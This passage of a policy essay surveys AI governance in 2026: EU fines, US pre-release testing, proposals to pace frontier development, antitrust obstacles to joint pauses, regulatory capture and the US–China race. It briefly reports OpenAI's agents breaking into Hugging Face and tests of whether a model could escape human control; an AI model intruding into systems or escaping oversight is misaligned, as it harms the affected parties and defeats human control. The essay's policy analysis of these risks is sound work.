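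Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, or about 11 days' sales instead of eight minutes'. For a company with sales of $17 billion a quarter, that would be about $2 billion. If rushing were worth $550 million to the company, a $2 billion fine would deter it if it thought the chance of having to pay was at least 27%. The Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026, so companies have had little chance to learn how likely they are.

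Like California's car rules, the Act reaches foreign companies because they want to sell in a large market. Its weakness is that most of its duties apply only once a developer puts the model on that market. A company could use a model internally for months, including to build its successor, before many of those duties applied.

### Testing before release in the United States

An American executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

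An October analysis on the legal website Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. A company can refuse the test, but after seeing the government take a rival's products off the market, it has good reason to get approval first. If the withdrawal cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for those 19 days, the loss was about $240 million.

That penalty is large enough to change decisions, but nobody outside the administration knows where the standard is set. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Companies therefore can't tell which precautions would satisfy the standard or whether their rivals face the same one. Officials could hold one company's model for a month and approve another's without delay, which would change who wins the race without making either company more careful.

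### Proposals for binding rules

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compared political institutions dealing with AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a day to say hello. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to stop dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he set out three steps for pacing the whole field.

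The first step is embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has since let in. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and the finished models. An evaluator who is there every day has a better chance of noticing that a test was cut short than a yearly auditor, who sees what the company has prepared for the visit. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't send its supervisor away, an AI company can withdraw its invitation to an evaluator, so Amodei asks governments to make the access compulsory.

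In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on how fast unchecked progress can go. Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

By November Amodei had turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles:

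- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

The first three would mostly tell outsiders how dangerous a model is and whether its developer has kept its word. The two limits on speed would restrict even a careful, honest company, and would cost the most. Their effect depends on the details. For example, Gould and Bostock estimate that waiting 14 days after training each model would delay superintelligence by 37 days, while waiting 60 days would delay it by 126.

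OpenAI's leaders had proposed something similar globally in May 2023. They wrote that the most powerful projects would probably need an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. They also raised the possibility of an agreed yearly limit on the growth of capabilities. For three years OpenAI did little to slow its own work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported in July. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed a petition for pacing, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

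Members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules than any now in force. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. The minimum fine of $1 million a day is about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, so compliance would depend mostly on the bill's ban on releasing untested systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

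Anthropic has been circulating a draft of its own, which *Politico* published in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weak. It would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording of that part because it wasn't precise enough.

The burden of proof matters greatly when the evidence is poor. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that a new model could cause a catastrophe range from 0.1% to 10%. A licensing rule would delay the model's release because the developer has to show that it is safe, while Anthropic's draft would allow the release because the government has to show that the danger is imminent. The draft would stop the clearest cases, but a race to the bottom does much of its damage in the doubtful ones. However, a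 licensing office that demanded certainty would keep people from using many harmless models.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Companies could also slow down together without waiting for Congress, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. These include agreements to limit output, and Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could look just like such an agreement.

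Felstead works through a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| How the companies pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because they have made no agreement |
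| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| All sign a formal agreement | High, because they have promised each other to limit output |
| A statute requires all of them to stop | Largely disappears, because they are obeying the law |

The first arrangement carries the least legal risk but also does the least to restrain a race. A working pause needs commitments, notice to the other firms, inspection and some consequence for cheating, and those same features help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms stop more readily when they can see each other stop, but the arrangements that let them see this could become evidence against them under the Sherman Act.

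A company might defend the pause by arguing that it protects the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. An association of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful.

Such a ruling leaves out the harm to outsiders, as the two-firm example shows. When both firms were careful, they gained 10 between them and outsiders avoided 70 of harm. Suppose that customers lose 30 because new products arrive later. Everyone together is then 50 better off, but a court that looks only at the market sees customers losing 30. If the agreement had prevented only 10 of harm to outsiders, everyone together would have been 10 worse off. To tell a good pause from a bad one, a judge would have to estimate the harm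 to outsiders, which antitrust judges are not trained to do and arguably have no authority to do.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues for limited protection for companies that cooperate on safety. Most such cooperation might survive in court, but companies still risk years of litigation, class actions, and damages of three times their customers' losses. If subscribers proved that a joint delay had cost them $200 million, the companies would owe $600 million. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that antitrust worries could be the reason. He also finds a possible problem in OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to building AGI and to start assisting it. The project would presumably have to accept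 the help, which could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors.

Congress has made exceptions to antitrust law before. A 1984 law protects joint research from *per se* treatment, but it doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Felstead proposes extending the 1984 law to pauses that have a specific safety trigger, a time limit and some form of review. Without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and could give opinions on particular plans in advance.

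In September 2026, within about two weeks of Amodei's call for pacing, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of illegally coordinating to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Public praise for the same idea from several executives is weak evidence of an agreement, but the companies still have to pay lawyers to defend them.

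Opponents of an exemption distrust the companies asking for it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, so he helps the six companies set common safety deadlines while leading an agency that could investigate them for cooperating too closely. The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). On the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

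Antitrust specialists are more open to AI companies cooperating on safety than to an antitrust exemption for that cooperation. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of them about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the companies had shown they don't put public safety first. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

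Antitrust guidance is probably enough for sharing incidents and test methods, since companies remain free to compete on products and speed. A joint pause carries a legal risk that a reassuring letter from an agency can't fully remove, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. An antitrust exemption would allow companies to agree to a pause, but it wouldn't make Amazon or Moonshot join or stop a signatory from leaving when it saw a chance to win, and the companies would decide for themselves how strict the pause was. A law requiring the pause would remove the antitrust problem and cover every developer within its reach. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near future.

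The baselines in place at the start of December 2026, together with the two older sets of pledges, compare as follows:

| Baseline | Coverage | Level | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | 16 companies | General promises | Public statements | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Each company sets its own limit | Published frameworks | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies, without Microsoft and Amazon | Each company's internal standards | Auditors the companies hire, and board committees | None |
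| California's SB 53 | Large developers, including some internal use | Disclosure, plus keeping one's own promises | Reports to the state, and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers | Much as in California | Reports to the state within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Large developers | Much as in California | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | State enforcement |
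| EU AI Act and its code | Powerful models on the European market | Duty to reduce serious risks, to a limit the regulator can reject | The regulator, and outside evaluators under the code | Up to 3% of yearly turnover |
| U.S. testing before release | The most capable models, nominally by consent | Secret | Government testers | Possible withdrawal from the market |

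## Protected incumbents, newcomers and rivals abroad

Anthropic and OpenAI lead the market, and both have asked for stricter rules than most of those now in force. Critics suspect the two companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to comply with. Other critics worry about competitors that American and European rules may not reach, especially in China.

### How a costly rule can pay

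Regulatory capture occurs when rules are shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. A standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares before deregulation. In 40 years it never approved a new major long-distance airline, or "trunk carrier" (The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture*, 2026).

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs its rivals more, the market price may rise by more than the firm's own costs, or the rivals may close and the firm may gain their customers. They called this strategy raising rivals' costs.

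Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* argues that compulsory audits would drive out small developers and benefit the largest companies, which could easily absorb the cost. Suppose a yearly safety audit costs any AI developer $20 million. Ten small developers that each sell $30 million a year and make $3 million in profit would go out of business. If one large developer picked up half of their sales and kept half of that revenue as profit, it would gain $75 million and pay $20 million for the audit.

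Also in 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how such rules win public support. Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, made the moral argument for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited from the same laws because they had no legal competition on Sundays. The two groups did not have to cooperate. In AI, one company can both make the moral argument for a rule and profit from it.

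### The case against the leading companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. For example, they would make its competitors adopt testing that Anthropic already does.

Karpf also expects the company to win over the independent evaluators who work inside it. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. Karpf thinks such checks work only when a government enforces them. But even compulsory access, which Amodei also wants, would still leave evaluators tempted by better-paid jobs. Raising their pay from a common fund might reduce this problem, as might barring them from joining the company for some years afterwards.

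In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that the big AI companies fear competition rather than their own products. Makers of AI gadgets told him at a trade show that they could switch to another chatbot with a click. Each AI company therefore has to keep paying for new models, and only a pact not to compete would let them stop. Antitrust law forbids such a pact, and cheap Chinese models would undercut it. Talk of superintelligence could persuade the government to solve both problems.

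Doctorow's race looks much like the one in the formal models. The main question is who would gain from ending it. If the danger is mostly hype, the companies gain at their customers' expense, but if it is real, outsiders may gain far more than the companies do. We can't tell which is true from low switching costs.

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects to the kind of regulation the industry wants and lists its requests for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal override of state laws. The Civil Aeronautics Board also regulated a single industry, airlines. Lawmakers' lack of expertise adds to the problem. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* notes that lawmakers who know little about AI turn to the companies they mean to regulate.

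Some critics have money at stake too. Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm funds start-ups, said that parts of President Biden's executive order on AI were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). Joe Lonsdale's criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interested because he has invested in Anthropic. He warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, a market that a few sellers control (Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*).

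### Exempting small companies

The simplest reply to these critics is a size threshold. If the audit in the example applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as the main duties in California's and New York's laws do, all ten small developers would stay in business, and the large developer would pay $20 million and gain nothing. The audit would cost 4% of revenue for a developer at the threshold and about 0.03% for Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate of sales.

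A company with revenue of $490 million, just below the threshold, has a reason to stop growing, and a small developer that is exempt can still release a dangerous model. Thresholds also don't help a large competitor that has to start paying for a precaution the leader already takes. Karpf describes this advantage for the leader, but if the precaution is worth taking, the leader was at a disadvantage until its competitors had to take it too.

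### Telling fear from self-interest

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model shows why a company can ask for a slowdown in good faith and still race. Its employees can likewise ask for one in good faith and keep doing the work. In July, 1,134 people at AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The AI Daily Brief reports that critics of such appeals mostly said the employees could simply stop doing the work. But one employee who stops changes very little, because colleagues or competitors will carry on.

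A company's motive for supporting a rule is easier to judge from whom it wants the rule to bind. If it wants relief from a race, the rule must bind its closest rivals, and whether it also binds small newcomers hardly matters, but if it wants protection from newcomers, the rule must bind them.

| Feature of the rule | A company seeking relief would | A company seeking protection would |
|---|---|---|
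| Size threshold | Accept a high one | Want a low one or none |
| Duties | Support limits that slow the leaders, itself included | Support fixed costs that it already pays |
| Help for small firms to comply | Support it | Oppose it |

Anthropic's record is mostly reassuring. It endorsed California's law, which exempts small developers from its main duties, and Amodei has proposed speed limits that would bind Anthropic itself. Its leaked draft bill is less reassuring. Making it hard for the government to block a model wouldn't keep newcomers out, but overriding state laws could spare the largest companies from stricter ones. That would be regulatory capture through weaker rules, which a size threshold can't prevent.

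Some behaviour fits both commercial self-interest and concern about misuse. When Nvidia organised a letter in July defending open-weight models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic didn't, the technology writer Mike Masnick reported. Anthropic sells closed models, so limits on open ones would help its business. But anyone who feared misuse would also hesitate to sign.

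A company can keep technical details secret for both safety and competitive reasons. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended OpenAI's secrecy on both grounds. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

The leading companies' motives matter less once a rule is in force, because outsiders can then look at its effects. If prices rise and newcomers disappear while incidents stay just as common, the rule has protected those companies, whatever they intended.

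### Fewer companies and more power

In the formal models, a race is usually safer with fewer competitors. But having fewer competitors also gives a few companies, or the government that controls them, more power over everyone else. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) notes the reverse problem, that measures to decentralise AI may make rules harder to enforce.

The essay *Taxi Driver* describes a dispute over whether AI is too dangerous to distribute or too dangerous to centralise, and points out that the United States treats firearms as both. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, similarly wants security rules that spread power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and third parties.

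A shared baseline can reduce the need to choose between safety and keeping power spread among competitors. In the 2013 race model, if every team has to keep its safety at 0.9 or above, the disaster risk is at most 10%, whether there are two teams or five. This result depends on the model's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If each team's system carried an independent 10% risk, the total would be 19% with two teams and 41% with five. Raising the minimum to 0.96 would lower the total for five teams to about 18%. A stricter rule could then improve safety as much as merging five teams into two, without concentrating power.

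### Leaders and laggards among states

A domestic baseline might slow a country's own developers but not foreign ones. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study how one state's lead over another affects the danger they share.

In their model, two states compete to be first to use a technology successfully. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. In each period, that knowledge has a fixed chance of rising one level, and the state either waits or uses some version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but a version weaker than the best a state could build is safer because the state understands it better. At level 3, a state can use the technology without risk.

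The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A disaster gives both states −1. Enmity is below 1, so a disaster is worse than losing.

In a simplified case, the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it gambles by using its best technology now, it has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and some chance of winning. If neither happens, it loses.

| Chance of winning by gambling | Enmity | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from gambling | Better choice |
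|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.28 | Wait |
| 4% | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.62 | Wait |
| 39% | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.21 | Wait |
| 39% | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.41 | Gamble |

The laggard gambles only when it hates losing and has a decent chance of winning. If it then catches up, the race becomes safer, because the laggard can use equally powerful technology that it understands better, at a 1% risk in one of the paper's examples. In the other three rows, the laggard was waiting, and catching up may give it a reason to act, which would make the race more dangerous.

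The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by hurrying too. If the laggard might cause a disaster that hurts both, the leader can prevent it by winning.

Safety research can also raise the overall chance of disaster, which reducing enmity never does. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version when the risk of doing so is above about 20%, but both use it at every stage when the risk is below about 17%. A discovery that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore make disaster more likely by leading both states to use it.

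So a baseline that narrows the leader's advantage doesn't always increase the shared danger. China's developers are close behind the American ones and build strong AI systems, so China looks more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one. But nobody has measured the enmity between the rivals, and the model of the race assumes a single decisive prize. It also doesn't address whether the world would be better off if one side won rather than the other.

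### For and against racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, and fears what a dictatorship would do with it. He also argues that a two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would let a country spend months making its systems safe.

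That is a good argument for protecting a lead, for instance by guarding AI companies' secrets against theft, but a weaker one against a baseline. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions, and a company with domestic rivals may not do so unless a rule requires it.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries shouldn't give up safety rules to win the AI race. He says leads don't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Rules also slow development less than people assume, he argues, citing a pilot of an American risk-management framework in which 67% of participants said it had streamlined their work. He adds that haste weakens security because dangerous capabilities spread to rivals and criminals.

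His evidence on cost is the weakest, because a voluntary framework that tidies up a company's paperwork is very different from a rule that delays its best model. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so every week of delay reduces what they can recover. The evidence on leads is stronger, and it weakens the case for sacrificing safety to gain a few months.

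### What China's developers and government are doing

Chinese developers have published little about safety. An analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 found safety reports from the developer for only 3.6% of them, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. She also describes a recent change:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of frontier risks.
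- DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed.

These steps resemble what Western companies do, but a few reports don't show how strict the tests were or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

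Since 2023, China's government has required security assessments for many public chatbots, with much of the attention on political content. A policy framework from September 2026 also covers the risk of losing control of AI, and officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Thorbecke points out that a ruling party obsessed with control has little reason to leave AI unchecked.

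Agreement with the United States is still limited. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The U.S. Treasury secretary said leaders agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Neither statement sets a standard for training or testing a model. A hotline for AI incidents requires even less of the two governments, since one can warn the other about runaway agents even if they don't trust each other. However, a hotline can't show either government whether a developer has skipped its tests.

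American export controls don't require China's agreement. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, though in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips there. Eric Miller, in *Anthropic Armageddon*, argues that the controls backfired because Beijing then spent billions on its own chip industry. But China was already investing heavily in chips by 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing effort. In Stafford and colleagues' model, controls make a race safer if they put a rival hopelessly behind, but may not if they leave it capable and frustrated.

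Chips matter less to someone who only wants to run a finished model. Chinese open-weight models are now the global default for developers who want to download and modify a model, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million downloads from Hugging Face in January 2026. Many of those downloads may be repeats or tests, but the total still shows how easily the models cross borders.

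### How far behind outsiders must be

A baseline that delays each model by one month keeps its members ahead of an outsider that is two months behind, but a six-month delay lets the outsider overtake them. A rule that permanently slows progress shrinks the lead gradually. If an outsider needs *L* months to reach the leader's present level, and the rule slows the leader to a fraction *f* of the outsider's speed, the outsider catches up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months.

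| Outsider's lag | Baseline slows progress by a fifth | Baseline slows progress by half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 20 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 60 months | 24 months |

These times assume that the outsider's speed stays the same. If half of its progress comes from copying the leader, it slows down too and takes twice as long to catch up, and if all of its progress comes from copying, it never overtakes.

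How much the lag matters also depends on the harm. An open-weight model with dangerous hacking skills makes them available to everyone, so a baseline that doesn't cover it can only delay the misuse. Defenders can repair a lot of software in six months, roughly the lag that Barry measured for hacking skills. Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* suggests that a month after the White House blocked Anthropic's Fable, Chinese models may have nearly matched it at hacking. If so, restricting American models gave defenders very little extra time. The lag matters much less for accidents inside companies, because members' precautions still help when a company outside the baseline is careless.

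Governments can try to reduce leakage by applying the same rule to every model sold in their market, as the EU does. They can stop a cloud company from offering an unsafe foreign model, but they can't easily stop people from running a copy they have already downloaded. Extending the rule to cheap foreign models also renews the suspicion of regulatory capture. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that American companies are warning of danger just as Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

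Exempting open models would ease that suspicion but make the leakage worse. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can both let anyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. A rule based on what any developer's model can do in tests would avoid favouring open or closed developers by name. Without free or subsidised testing, though, the rule would raise small developers' costs.

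### When a minimum becomes a maximum

A minimum standard can also become the most that anyone does. In the race model, both teams chose exactly the minimum, but they would have been less careful without it. A minimum lowers standards only if it makes some company less careful than it would otherwise have been. This could happen if an official certificate made all approved models look equally safe to customers, or if courts treated compliance as proof of proper care. Publishing detailed test results would help with the first problem. Legislators can address the second by keeping companies liable even if they comply.

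Old minimums can become dangerously low. British rules set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, but the top category began at 10,000 tons. The *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, carried more boats than the rules required, but they had room for only about half the people aboard.

A rule can also require the wrong thing. After the *Titanic* sank, the United States passed a law requiring more lifeboats. Before the law took effect, the owners of the *Eastland*, a Great Lakes excursion ship that already tended to lean, added boats and rafts high on the ship, which made it less stable. Three weeks later, in July 1915, it rolled over at its dock in Chicago and 844 people died.

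In AI, a rule requiring Anthropic's classifiers of early 2025 would have locked in that design, and the company had a far cheaper version within a year. A rule can avoid this by setting a required result, such as a limit on how much a model may help an attacker, and letting developers choose how to meet it. Inspectors then need more skill, because the result is harder to check than the presence of a particular classifier.

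Any fixed test will also need frequent revision. If a rule were reviewed every two years, then at the rate METR reported in November, models at each review could complete tasks about 100 times as long as those at the previous one. An AI regulator could be given the power to update its tests quickly, much as members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits. But every revision gives the largest companies another chance to shape the rule, so the regulator needs its own testers, who can judge a new safeguard without relying on the company that built it.
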